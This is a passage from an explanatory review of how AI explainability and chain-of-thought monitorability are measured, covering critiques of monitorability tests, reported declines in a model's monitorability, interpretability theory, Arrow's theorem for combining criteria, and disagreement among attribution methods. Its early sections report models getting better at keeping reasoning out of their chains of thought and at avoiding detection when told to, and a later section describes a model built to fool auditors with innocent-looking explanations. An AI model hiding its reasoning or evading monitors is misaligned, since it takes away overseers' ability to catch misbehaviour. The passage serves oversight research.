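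This is a clear improvement, but it discards a lot of data. With only 18 runs of each kind, even a hint that doubles the rate of an answer from 30% to 60% would fail about half the time. When the critics tried hint tests on three open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, an average of 16% to 24% of the questions qualified on two datasets, and 3% to 5% on a third. Different questions qualified for different models, so if one model scores 0.7 and another scores 0.6, the gap may come from the difference in questions.

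The critics also found that some of the programming tasks meant to be impossible had honest solutions. These tasks set a length limit by dividing the length of a known solution by a random number. In one case, the known solution had 1,317 characters and the limit was 96, but a model found an honest solution with 93. The test counts this solution as cheating, so a monitor's score falls when it correctly reports no cheating. When the critics counted only clear cases of cheating, the g-mean on the tasks with length limits rose by about 17 percentage points.

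The critics' most serious objection is that only outcome-property tests measure the detection of harmful actions. Intervention tests measure how well a model's reasoning reveals what influenced its answer, and process tests measure how fully it spells out its steps. A model could mention every hint from a professor in its chain of thought and still write nothing revealing before it pays a fraudster. The critics would like to see a shared collection of real incidents, though they doubt that AI companies would contribute theirs.

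OpenAI had already answered part of this objection. In December, it acknowledged that its tests might be unrealistic, that models might recognize them as tests, and that results might not carry over to misbehavior in real use. It also argued for keeping tests of harmless behavior, because better-behaved models misbehave less often during testing, which leaves less to measure. But OpenAI called it an open question how well harmless tests predict real failures, so the objection stands for now.

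### Falling scores in 2026

Guan and colleagues promised in April that OpenAI would publish monitorability results in its system cards, the documents that describe a model's safety tests, for as long as monitoring remains an important part of its safety strategy. They also added results to older cards, going back to the one for o3. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that monitorability was lower than for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought.

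Shorter reasoning, which is harder to monitor, can't fully explain Astra's decline. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as saying that monitorability was significantly lower "across most output token lengths", even for a monitor with access to both the reasoning and the actions. The decline was uneven, and Astra did about as well as Sol on some tests.

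The card also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol, meaning that it acts more reliably as its developers intend. In a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for serious misaligned behavior. If the monitor that raised the flags relied on chains of thought, this figure is hard to interpret on its own. Suppose Sol misbehaved 1,000 times and the monitor caught 90% of cases, raising 900 flags. Astra could receive 450 flags by misbehaving 500 times if the monitor caught 90% of cases, or by misbehaving 1,000 times if it caught 45%. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra is better aligned, including a new set of alignment tests. But the example shows why alignment and the monitor's ability to catch misbehavior need separate grades, as the defenders of g-mean² argue, and why neither grade is much use to an overseer without the other.

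*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (OpenAI, 2026) studied two indirect measures of monitorability, which are how much a model can do without a chain of thought and how well it can control what its chain of thought contains. Models that were better at predicting text after pretraining could do more without a chain of thought, and some changes in architecture also increased this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

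The link with pretraining has some support from outside the company. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected further evidence for it and asked all leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models.

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their chains of thought, which it called good news, and that this control quickly decreased with more training after pretraining. But Astra is much better at it. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed instructions about their content 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 16.1% of the time, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking almost never did (1.7%).

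The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, sees a similar trend. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight might get worse. By December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) had reported that several of the properties that make systems monitorable were weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some were weakening faster than the institute had expected.

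One of these properties is a model's need to write out its reasoning. According to a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra could solve math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out its working. The best model tested before it could only solve problems that would take about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, and Astra's may be too high if the model had seen similar problems in training. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words. When researchers told models to avoid detection, recent models succeeded more often than earlier ones.

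Most of these findings are about what models can do when asked. A model that can solve a 40-minute problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out in ordinary use, and the institute has no figures on how often models leave reasoning out unprompted. So the indirect measures can't replace a detection score, although they may give earlier warning that the score is about to fall.

UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability more broadly than OpenAI's tests do. The definition covers how well people can tell what a system is doing and "whether it is functioning as intended", and the things to detect include honest mistakes. An invoice agent that misreads a decimal point has no bad intention for its chain of thought to reveal, so it might score well on a test of how reliably a monitor catches its cheating but badly on a similar test for its errors.

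Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards chains of thought for being informative about the model's own output. If C is the chain of thought and Y the output, the quantity to increase is their mutual information,

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output beforehand and H(Y | C) is what remains after reading the chain of thought. No monitor takes part in the training, so the model doesn't get a reward for fooling one. Bakker and Anwar tried this on three models whose chains of thought had become less monitorable, for example because training had compressed them, and monitorability improved in all three. In models that nobody had degraded in this way, monitors became better at predicting unsafe responses.

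This could also help with the worry that a grade stops being valid once developers try to raise it. The training rewards information rather than the monitor's score, so a higher score afterwards is better evidence of real improvement than if developers had trained on the score itself. But the reward is the same whether or not the information is relevant. A chain of thought could make it very easy to predict which supplier the invoice agent will pay without mentioning that the account belongs to a fraudster.

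## The view that there are only profiles for a purpose

Whether information is relevant depends on what somebody wants to know. An auditor looking for fraud needs to know who owns the account that the invoice agent is about to pay, while a supplier waiting for money needs to know why the payment is late. The same chain of thought might contain a good answer to one of these questions and a bad answer to the other.

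Some researchers and philosophers think a grade for explainability is incomplete unless it specifies an audience and a purpose. IEEE 7001 already grades systems separately for each audience, but on this view that is still too coarse, because the same user may need different explanations for different purposes. For example, a user may want to learn how far to rely on a system one week and to contest one of its decisions the next.

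### Several properties with one name

Lipton argued that interpretability is "not a monolithic concept". People ask for it because they want to trust a model, find causes, know whether it will work in new conditions, get useful information or check that decisions are fair. An explanation can serve one of these aims and work against another. In an example Lipton took from earlier research, a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk. These patients had died less often in the data because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. An explanation that revealed the model's rule would help a doctor understand the model but would mislead one who wanted to know what protects patients.

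Lipton also pointed out that people can give reasons for their decisions even though nobody can trace how their brains reached those decisions. A loan officer therefore does well on one popular notion of interpretability and badly on another. To use a single scale, we would have to rank the officer above or below the bank's decision tree, and it is hard to see what would justify either choice.

The philosopher Maya Krishnan, whose work is the subject of Pedeferri's *Against Interpretability* (2021), goes further, arguing that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms and is therefore a poor tool for solving the problems that led people to demand it. This suggests working on those problems directly. A bank worried about discrimination could compare its refusals across groups of similar applicants, whatever kind of model it uses.

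However, direct tests only work for problems that somebody has thought of. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue that explanations are needed when nobody can write down everything that matters. For example, no one can list every situation in which a complex system might fail, and a bank may not foresee every kind of bias. They also accept that some systems need no explanation, either because errors do little harm or because people have tested the system thoroughly in real use.

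Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* takes the pragmatist position that opacity in medical AI is a problem insofar as it threatens one of two purposes: making sure that a model works beyond the data it was developed on, and helping clinicians and machines make good decisions together. A hospital could meet the first purpose with trials at other hospitals and still fail at the second, and a single grade for the model's opacity wouldn't show that.

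### Real tasks, simple tasks and no people

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three ways to evaluate explanations:

- Application-grounded evaluation uses real people and real tasks. The bank's loan officers might review actual refusals with and without an explanation, while researchers count the mistakes they catch.
- Human-grounded evaluation uses real people and simpler tasks, such as predicting a model's output. The two-image test for vision models belongs here.
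- Functionally grounded evaluation uses no people. Researchers compute a stand-in for quality, such as the number of questions in a tree.

The quicker methods depend on the slower ones. The size of a decision tree is a reasonable stand-in for tests with people only if somebody has shown that people do better with smaller trees. But *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of research on language models, found that researchers rarely ran application-grounded tests because of the time they take. Doshi-Velez and Kim also asked how anyone could compare models that are simple in different ways. One model might use five facts about an applicant, and another might compare her with five typical customers. Both would score 5, but there is no basis for treating the two scores as equivalent.

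Their paper nevertheless contains a way to find out whether a common scale exists. Imagine a table with a row for each real task, a column for each explanation method, and in each cell how well people did. Call the entry for task i and method j M_ij. If one quality were all that mattered, the table might have the form

M_ij = a_i · b_j

where b_j is the quality of the method and a_i, a positive number, is how much the task rewards it. Every task would then rank the methods in the same order, and b would be the common scale. If the table needs two factors, say quickness and completeness, the order can change. A one-line explanation might be best at a hospital bedside and a forty-page one best in an audit.

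Doshi-Velez and Kim hypothesized that several factors matter, including the time available, the user's expertise, and whether the user needs to understand one decision or the whole model. Filling in the table would be expensive because every cell needs an experiment in a real application.

### Which criteria matter for which use

In 2022, Liao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, tried a cheaper approach and asked people what they would need. They surveyed 35 experts on explainable AI and 32 crowd workers who owned financial assets. Both groups rated 12 criteria from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important) for several uses. These are the combined averages for five of the criteria and three of the uses:

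| Criterion | Learning what the AI can do | Deciding with its help | Auditing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the model | 4.10 | 4.22 | 4.66 |
| Clear about its own limits | 4.24 | 4.24 | 4.36 |
| Easy to understand | 4.24 | 4.07 | 3.60 |
| Complete | 3.45 | 3.34 | 4.28 |
| Tailored to the reader | 3.94 | 3.58 | 2.87 |

Completeness ranked tenth of the 12 criteria for people making a decision and third for auditors. Among the experts, the relative importance of the criteria varied significantly with the use (p = 0.038) but not with the application (investing, lending, hiring, medical diagnosis or predicting reoffending). Only about seven experts rated each application, though, so the survey could easily have missed a difference.

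The ratings also offer some support for a common scale. Changing the use changed the order of the criteria but didn't reverse it: in the combined ratings, faithfulness never ranked below fourth and novelty never ranked above eleventh. These ratings are opinions, since nobody had to do any of the tasks using an explanation.

### Changing the reader

In *Who Are You Explaining To?*, Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) varied the audience while keeping the evidence the same. They trained models to predict diabetes and stroke and used SHAP to explain the predictions. Fourteen setups built on language models then turned the SHAP values into text for patients, clinicians, data scientists or no particular reader. Three other language models ranked the 14 texts for each audience.

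The team's own text for patients ranked first with that audience, scoring +6.27 on a scale where 0 is average. For data scientists, it scored −4.88. A text with score s beats an average text with probability 1/(1 + e^−s), so this one would win over 99% of the time for patients and under 1% of the time for data scientists. However, the judges were AI models, and the study's 15 human participants rated only texts for their own group, so it is unclear whether real patients and data scientists would disagree this strongly.

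Naming an audience didn't always produce a reliable grade either. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the judges' agreement was at least 0.82 for patients and data scientists, but only 0.34 (diabetes) and 0.45 (stroke) for clinicians. Musicco and colleagues think this reflects the variety of acceptable clinical styles. If they are right, "clinician" is too broad an audience for one grade, and the profile view has no obvious rule for when to stop dividing audiences into narrower ones.

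Defenders of measurement can reply that even if a quantity depends on the audience, it can be measured once someone specifies the audience. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025) took this approach to a model's inputs in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*. If a bank tells an applicant that her "income" and "character" were too low, she will know what "income" means but perhaps not "character". The researchers wrote two questionnaires to measure how well people think they understand an input, one with 8 items for numerical inputs and one with 9 for categorical inputs. They tested the questionnaires on 1,440 people, who rated inputs such as credit score and cholesterol.

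The answers fell into two groups, those about whether people knew what the input meant and how it was measured, and those about whether it made sense to use it for the prediction. A statistical model with two underlying qualities fitted the answers far better than a model with one, so a single number would not capture both, even for one audience and one input.

The second group of items may not measure understanding, though. It includes the statement that it is fair for the input to influence the outcome. An applicant could understand how a lender uses her debts and still call it unfair. The participants also came from the general population of six English-speaking countries, so the study doesn't show that the questionnaires work the same way for loan officers.

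### How often one system wins on everything

A profile can settle a comparison without any weighing if one system is better on every criterion. Suppose there are k criteria and no ties, and each system is equally likely to win on each criterion, independently of the others. System A wins on all of them with probability (1/2)^k, and so does system B, so the chance that either one does is

2 · (1/2)^k = 2^(1−k)

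The chance that one of two systems comes first on every criterion is 1 in 2 for two criteria, 1 in 16 for five, and 1 in 2,048 for the 12 criteria in Liao and colleagues' survey. The chance falls as more systems are compared. For n systems and k criteria it is n^(1−k), or 1 in 10,000 for ten systems and five criteria.

One system is much more likely to win on every criterion when the criteria are related. Let the difference between A and B on criterion i be S + E_i, where S is shared by all k criteria and E_i is specific to criterion i. Suppose that S and the E_i are independent and follow the same continuous distribution, symmetric around zero. A wins on every criterion exactly when −S is smaller than every E_i. Since −S has the same distribution as each E_i, it is the smallest of these k + 1 numbers with probability 1/(k + 1). B has the same chance of winning on every criterion, so the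 probability that one of them does is 2/(k + 1). For five criteria this is 1 in 3, compared with 1 in 16 if the criteria are independent.

The six vision models that Colin and colleagues tested show the same effect. In 11 of the 15 possible pairs, one model was ahead on localizability, plausibility and agreement. If the criteria were independent, we would expect about four such pairs. Counting people's confidence as a fourth criterion reduces the number from 11 to 6, partly because their confidence about DINOv2 was misplaced. Adding a misleading criterion to a profile can therefore hide a real difference between systems.

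### What Arrow's theorem rules out

When no system wins on everything, somebody has to combine the criteria. Majority voting can produce a cycle, as it did with the applicant, the manager and the engineer. In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that other voting rules have problems too. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, apply the theorem to AI benchmarks by treating criteria as voters. With at least three systems and two criteria, no rule can turn every possible set of rankings into one consistent ranking and also meet three conditions:

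- If every criterion ranks A above B, the result does too.
- No single criterion always decides the result.
- The order of A and B depends only on how the criteria rank those two, and not on any other system.

Averaging ranks breaks the last condition. Suppose the bank compares two explanation tools, and A is ahead on faithfulness and speed while B is ahead on clarity. A's average rank is (1 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1.33 and B's is 1.67, so A wins. If the bank then adds C and D, which are worse than B on all three measures but clearer than A, A's ranks become 1, 1 and 4, with an average of 2, while B's average stays at 1.67. B now wins only because two inferior tools were added. Gordienko and colleagues found reversals of this kind in 44 of the 57 subjects in a benchmark.

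*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) distinguishes benchmarks that combine rankings from those that combine numerical scores, and applies Arrow's theorem to the first kind. Combining scores avoids the theorem, but it requires the differences between scores to be meaningful, which they aren't for ordinal grades. It also doesn't guarantee stability. Social Foundations of Computation, the group that maintains the results, reports that in tests on seven benchmarks that combine scores and eleven that combine rankings, the more a benchmark's tasks disagree, the more sensitive it is to trivial changes.

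The theorem applies only to rules that must work for every possible set of rankings, so it does not rule out every way of ranking systems by explainability. Real criteria often produce rankings that follow a pattern. Suppose the systems can be arranged in a line so that each criterion ranks one position highest and ranks systems lower the farther they are from it in either direction. Majority voting among an odd number of criteria then always gives a consistent order. Gordienko and colleagues suggest that size could be such a line, with small models ranking highest on interpretability and medium or large ones on accuracy.

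They also counted how often majority voting gave a consistent ranking. It did so every time with three measures of accuracy, and in 81% of cases with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. Explainability criteria that measure nearly the same thing should therefore be easy to combine, and combining them should get harder as they become more varied.

Arrow's ban on letting one criterion decide is also less compelling here than in politics, because criteria, unlike voters, have no right to be heard. An auditor may reasonably rank systems by faithfulness alone. But a consistent ranking can still be worthless, for example if every criterion rewards long documents.

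### Rules for buyers and regulators

A complete profile would be of little use to a hospital that has to buy one product, or to a regulator that has to approve or reject it. *Explainability in Context* (Bello, Bello and colleagues, 2025) lists five broad audiences from the literature. Combined with the six uses and 12 criteria in Liao and colleagues' survey, these would give a complete profile 360 grades.

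Liao and colleagues suggest calculating a weighted score for each use, with the importance ratings as a guide to the weights. Using the ratings themselves as weights can give badly wrong results. The 12 average ratings for auditing add up to 43.91, of which faithfulness contributes 4.66, or about 11%. An explanation that got 1 out of 5 for faithfulness and 5 for everything else would have a weighted average of 4.58, which would look excellent even though faithfulness was clearly rated the most important criterion for auditing. Part of the problem is that "not important" counts as 1 instead of 0, so even irrelevant criteria add to the score.

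Gordienko and colleagues propose a procedure that avoids weights. A buyer first checks whether majority voting gives a consistent ranking. If it doesn't, the buyer looks for a system that beats each of the others. If there is none, the buyer takes the smallest group whose members all beat everything outside it, and chooses from that shortlist by whatever matters most for the application. On 80 datasets from a public collection, the procedure gave a full ranking for 40, a single winner for another 21, a shortlist for 18 and no help for the remaining one.

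Regulators more often need minimum requirements. Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainability*, who work at the US Food and Drug Administration, propose a scorecard for explanations in medical devices that names the audience, the task and the model. It covers four criteria, in this order:

1. Consistency: similar inputs get similar explanations.
2. Plausibility: the explanation matches what human experts would point to.
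3. Fidelity, their word for faithfulness.
4. Usefulness: the explanation helps clinicians do the task.

They set no pass marks, because developers must define and justify these for each application. An explanation should pass the first three tests before clinicians spend time on the fourth. In a trial on 150 synthetic breast scans, one heat-map method did better than another on both plausibility and fidelity, but the trial did not cover usefulness.

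Even the order of the tests depends on the purpose. Lago and colleagues describe a flawed classifier that uses patient information in the background of the image to tell sick patients from healthy ones. A heat map that highlighted this information would have high fidelity but low plausibility. They test plausibility first, so the heat map would fail and never be tested for fidelity. That may be sensible for a tool that helps radiologists find tumors, but an auditor would want to see that heat map first.

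## Do explanation methods agree with one another

Two respected methods for drawing a heat map of a classifier may highlight different parts of the same image, so an auditor's grade would depend partly on which method was used. A bank could change its explainability score by switching from LIME to SHAP without changing its loan model.

### How LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients work

LIME runs the model on many altered copies of an input and fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions.

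Averaging over every possible order takes too long when there are many features, so a common version of SHAP called KernelSHAP estimates the result. Like LIME, it fits a linear model to altered copies of the input, but it weights the copies by a formula from game theory. SHAP also has to replace any feature it leaves out, because a loan model, for example, can't run without an income. It usually uses values from other people in the data.

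Integrated gradients needs a model that has gradients, such as a neural network. A gradient shows how fast the output changes as each feature changes. The method starts from a baseline input x′, such as an all-black image, moves in a straight line to the actual input x, and averages the gradient along the way. The attribution for feature j is

(x_j − x′_j) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_j (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The results can differ, as the spam filter from earlier shows. Let a be 1 if the email contains "free" and 0 if it doesn't, define b the same way for "prize", and suppose the filter computes the probability as 0.1 + 0.1a + 0.4b + 0.3a²b. This gives the same four probabilities as before. For LIME, suppose the complete email has weight 1, copies missing one word have weight 0.5, and the copy missing both has weight 0.1. The table also includes the plain gradient at the complete email.

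| Method | "free" | "prize" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.40 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| SHAP | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

All four calculations are correct. SHAP and integrated gradients both divide the 0.8 difference between an email with both words and one with neither, but they divide it differently. Integrated gradients depends on what the formula does between 0 and 1, where there are no real emails. If the last term were 0.3ab, every email would get the same probability as before, but integrated gradients would match SHAP.

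### How often practitioners see disagreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often found that the methods disagreed. All but one thought that raw numbers from different methods were not directly comparable. They cared more about whether the methods picked the same top features, ranked them in the same order and gave them the same direction of effect.

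The team turned these concerns into six measures. Suppose two methods explain why the bank refused an applicant, and a minus sign means that a feature counted against her:

| Position | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income (−) | Missed payments (−) |
| 2 | Missed payments (−) | Income (−) |
| 3 | Years in job (+) | Years in job (−) |

Feature agreement is the share of top features that appear in both lists, which is 3/3. Rank agreement counts only features in the same position, so it is 1/3. Sign agreement counts features with the same direction and is 2/3. Signed rank agreement requires the same position and direction and is 0. The two remaining measures compare the order of features the user selects. For these three features, the methods agree on the order of two pairs out of three, and the rank correlation is 0.5. The same two explanations can therefore agree perfectly or not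 at all, depending on the measure.

Krishna's team then compared six methods on four datasets and, by their count, eight models. They tested LIME, KernelSHAP, integrated gradients, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) and Gradient × Input (which multiplies the gradient by the feature's value). The data covered criminal defendants, loan applicants, news stories and photographs.

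Agreement between methods varied a lot. For the news stories, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. For the photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP ranked large regions in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90, but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of only 0.001 on single pixels.

Scores on different datasets aren't comparable either. Krishna and colleagues compared top-five lists for the data on defendants, which had seven features. Any two such lists share at least three features, so feature agreement can't fall below 0.6, and two random lists would average 0.71. With the 20 features in the loan data, they would average 0.25. Krishna and colleagues found more disagreement on the loan data and suggested the larger number of features as one possible reason.

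In a separate survey, 25 researchers and practitioners looked at pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. They picked KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it and Gradient × Input in 7%. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that an explanation matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is risky because an explanation that exposes a flaw in the model will often look wrong. Fourteen participants had encountered conflicting explanations in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb to choose between them, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and only two suggested measuring faithfulness.

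### Different methods compute different quantities

Two explanation methods can disagree and both be correct. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, say disagreement comes mainly from the choice of baseline. In one of their examples, a feature has an average of 2 and adds its value to the output. When the feature is at its average, its attribution is 2 if the baseline is zero and 0 if the baseline is the average. Both numbers are right, but the first could put the feature at the top of a ranking and the second could put it at the bottom.

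To test this diagnosis, they trained networks on artificial data in which they knew the true effect of every feature. With standard preprocessing, most methods produced attributions that closely followed the true effects, apart from shifts and changes of scale. But the better method depended on what the researchers wanted to know. The plain gradient did badly at following the true effects, but it was almost perfect at telling 10 features that mattered from 10 that didn't when the effects were linear, while integrated gradients had clear weaknesses on that task.

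The artificial data contained no correlated features and no interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. That is a serious gap, because Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, name these as the two main sources of disagreement. (Wright is a co-author of both papers.) Their example is the model

f = 3X₁X₂ + X₃ + 2X₄

where X₁ averages zero and X₂ is equally likely to be 1 or −1. Take a case with X₁ = 2 and X₂ = 1, so that the first term is 6. A method that considers X₁ alone and averages over X₂ gives it 0. A method that removes X₁ from the complete input gives it 6, and SHAP splits the 6 between the two features and gives it 3. If an analyst looks only at cases with X₂ = 1, the first term becomes 3X₁ and all three methods give 6. GRANITE searches for regions of the data in which methods agree in this way.

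Correlation causes a separate disagreement. X₄ tends to be close to X₃, which is also either 1 or −1. When X₄ = 1, a method that ignores the correlation gives X₄ an attribution of 2. A method that also credits X₄ for the information it provides about X₃ gives it about 2.76.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many disagreements between explanation methods to five choices that users rarely see. The most important for SHAP is the value function, which defines what the model would output if only some of the features were known. The others are the baseline, the path from the baseline to the input, the way inputs are altered, and the rule for passing credit back through a network. They conclude that disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share the first four choices, and that it otherwise reflects differences in those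 choices.

The three methods each give X₁ a different value because the model multiplies X₁ by X₂. They would agree if the model only added up separate effects of independent features. Disagreement can therefore be a useful sign that a model has interactions or correlated inputs, though it doesn't show which explanation to use.

Some disagreement, however, is sampling error. LIME and KernelSHAP usually test a random sample of altered inputs, so two runs on the same prediction can differ. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, found that the default sample sizes in a popular software package, 50 for LIME and 25 for KernelSHAP, were too small for many of their networks. Some networks needed up to twelve times as many samples as others, so no single default would suit them all.

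### What an attribution can't reveal

Suppose two loan models use only income, scaled so that the baseline is 0 and the applicant's income is 1. Both models give the baseline a score of 0.2 and the applicant a score of 0.6. The first model's score rises steadily with income, and the second's peaks at 0.9 halfway and then falls. Any method whose attributions must add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline score gives income 0.4 in both models. The applicant can't tell from this number whether earning more would help her.

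Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is very general. Their main theorem has four conditions:

- The method is complete, which means that the attributions add up to the model's output for this input minus its average output on the baseline.
- The method is linear. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.
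- The feature can vary continuously around its actual value, and the baseline includes some values outside the neighborhood that the user is asking about.
- The possible models are varied enough that, whatever a model does in that neighborhood, simple straight-line pieces can continue it elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear. Under these conditions, take any two ways in which the model might behave near the input, such as rising or falling with income, and any rule for telling them apart from the attribution alone. Then

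true positive rate + true negative rate ≤ 1

A coin toss also gets a sum of 1, so the attribution guarantees nothing better than guessing.

Each rate here is the lowest over all possible models, so this is a worst-case result, and SHAP might still work well on the model that a particular bank uses. But Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, and found that SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test of whether a feature mattered locally or which way to change it. The theorem doesn't cover LIME or plain gradients, which did much better than guessing on some of the tabular data. On images, no method did much better than guessing.

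Sarpong and Commey cite the theorem as showing that disagreement between methods is unavoidable. In the income example, though, all complete methods agree on 0.4, and the problem is that this answer doesn't help the applicant.

A more direct approach is to change the input and run the model again. Suppose the output can't change faster than the feature does, and an auditor wants to know whether a change of up to 0.05 in the feature can move the output by 0.01. By Bilodeau's formula, n random trials detect this with probability at least 1 − 0.6ⁿ and never produce a false positive, so five trials have at least a 92% chance of detecting it. Testing ten features together takes about 20,000 trials for a similar chance, because the trials needed grow exponentially with the number of features.

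Other theoretical results suggest that attributions are more useful for some models than for others. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight popular methods all approximate the model with a linear one, but differ in which nearby inputs they consider and how they measure error. They proved that an explanation that fits well in one neighborhood must fit badly in some other, unless the model is itself as simple as the explanation. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) similarly finds that common methods are uninformative without assumptions about the model, but become informative if it is simple or robust enough. This gives some support to ranking kinds of model, since attributions recover a linear model exactly. However, *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attributions fail even for some very simple functions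 with one group of correlated features, and that attributions to groups of features can avoid the problem.

### Equally accurate models get different explanations

Explanations can also differ because the models themselves differ. Müller and colleagues trained 100 networks on each of three tabular datasets and 20 on news stories. Networks for the same dataset received the same examples in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. They kept the networks whose accuracy was within 5% of the best. The outputs of these networks were almost indistinguishable, but a single attribution method often gave very different explanations for two of them.

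*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) extends the comparison to different kinds of model on 20 datasets. Among pairs of models that made the same prediction, 76.8% differed in at least one of their top three features, and 8.0% had none in common. In some cases, an applicant's sex was in the top three for logistic regression but not for XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. A fairness audit could therefore flag one model and clear the other, even though both made the same prediction.

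When two models refuse the same applicant but their explanations differ, both explanations might be faithful, because the models can reach the same answer from different information. It would be a mistake to treat either explanation as the reason such applicants get refused. If a bank retrains its model every month, the explanations its customers get could change even when the decisions barely change.

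The choice of network also affects which methods disagree. Müller and colleagues ranked all ten pairs of their five methods from most to least similar, separately for each network. Under the measures based on top features, the rankings correlated only moderately on average, and for some networks they were very different. This means no fixed conversion between methods would work across networks.

### Training a model so that methods agree

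Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, tried to remove the disagreement by changing the model. They trained networks to reduce

(1 − λ) · prediction error + λ · disagreement

where the disagreement was between the plain gradient and integrated gradients. A larger λ puts more weight on agreement.

Training networks to make two explanation methods agree increased their agreement on all three tabular datasets tested. In data on house prices, the share of feature pairs that the two methods ranked in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. For SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not used in the training, it rose from 56% to 79%. Accuracy fell as agreement rose, by less than two percentage points in an example on electricity data. All the networks remained more accurate than a linear model.

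The team worried that the methods might now agree on meaningless explanations, so they added random features that couldn't help with the predictions. On the electricity data, LIME put at least one of these in its top five for 11.8% of cases with ordinary training and 9.1% with the new training. This is reassuring, but it tests only whether useless features rank highly. Every explanation could still omit a feature that the model relies on.

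The networks also became closer to linear, which may partly explain why the methods agreed. It can't fully explain it, because another technique made networks similarly linear with almost no gain in agreement. Schwarzschild and colleagues see consensus as a sanity check that makes the choice of method matter less, but they say it doesn't make a model inherently more interpretable.

Agreement between explanation methods is a fairly weak check on whether they are right, because many of the methods are closely related. SmoothGrad approaches the plain gradient as the noise shrinks, and LIME and KernelSHAP fit the same kind of linear model with different weights. When two such methods agree, they provide little independent confirmation. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, warns that "high agreement can still be jointly wrong".

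People can also produce false agreement on purpose. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack in which a model discriminates against real people but gives innocent-looking explanations under both LIME and KernelSHAP, so an auditor who compared the two explanations would find that they agreed. Both methods test the model on artificial inputs that differ from real data, and the attacker trains the model not to discriminate on those inputs.

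### A fair comparison

Researchers have to make two methods compute the same thing before they can tell whether the methods conflict. Sarpong and Commey propose checking that both explain the same output and treat the same things as features, then comparing their value functions and baselines, and then measuring each method's sampling error against a much longer run. Researchers should report a substantive disagreement only if the methods pass these checks. Few of the comparisons above would qualify. Krishna's team checked that their samples were large enough, but they compared methods in their usual forms, which use different baselines and handle missing features differently.

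If two methods share all of these choices and also treat interactions in the same way, they should give the same numbers. Any remaining difference would suggest a mistake in the calculation. The choice of baseline and value function depends on what the person wants to know, so the comparison wouldn't show which to use. An applicant who asks what would have got her the loan needs a different calculation from an auditor who asks whether the model uses her sex at all. Researchers could check each answer by changing the relevant input and rerunning the model. They should preferably use models with known interactions and correlated features, which Koenen and Wright left out.

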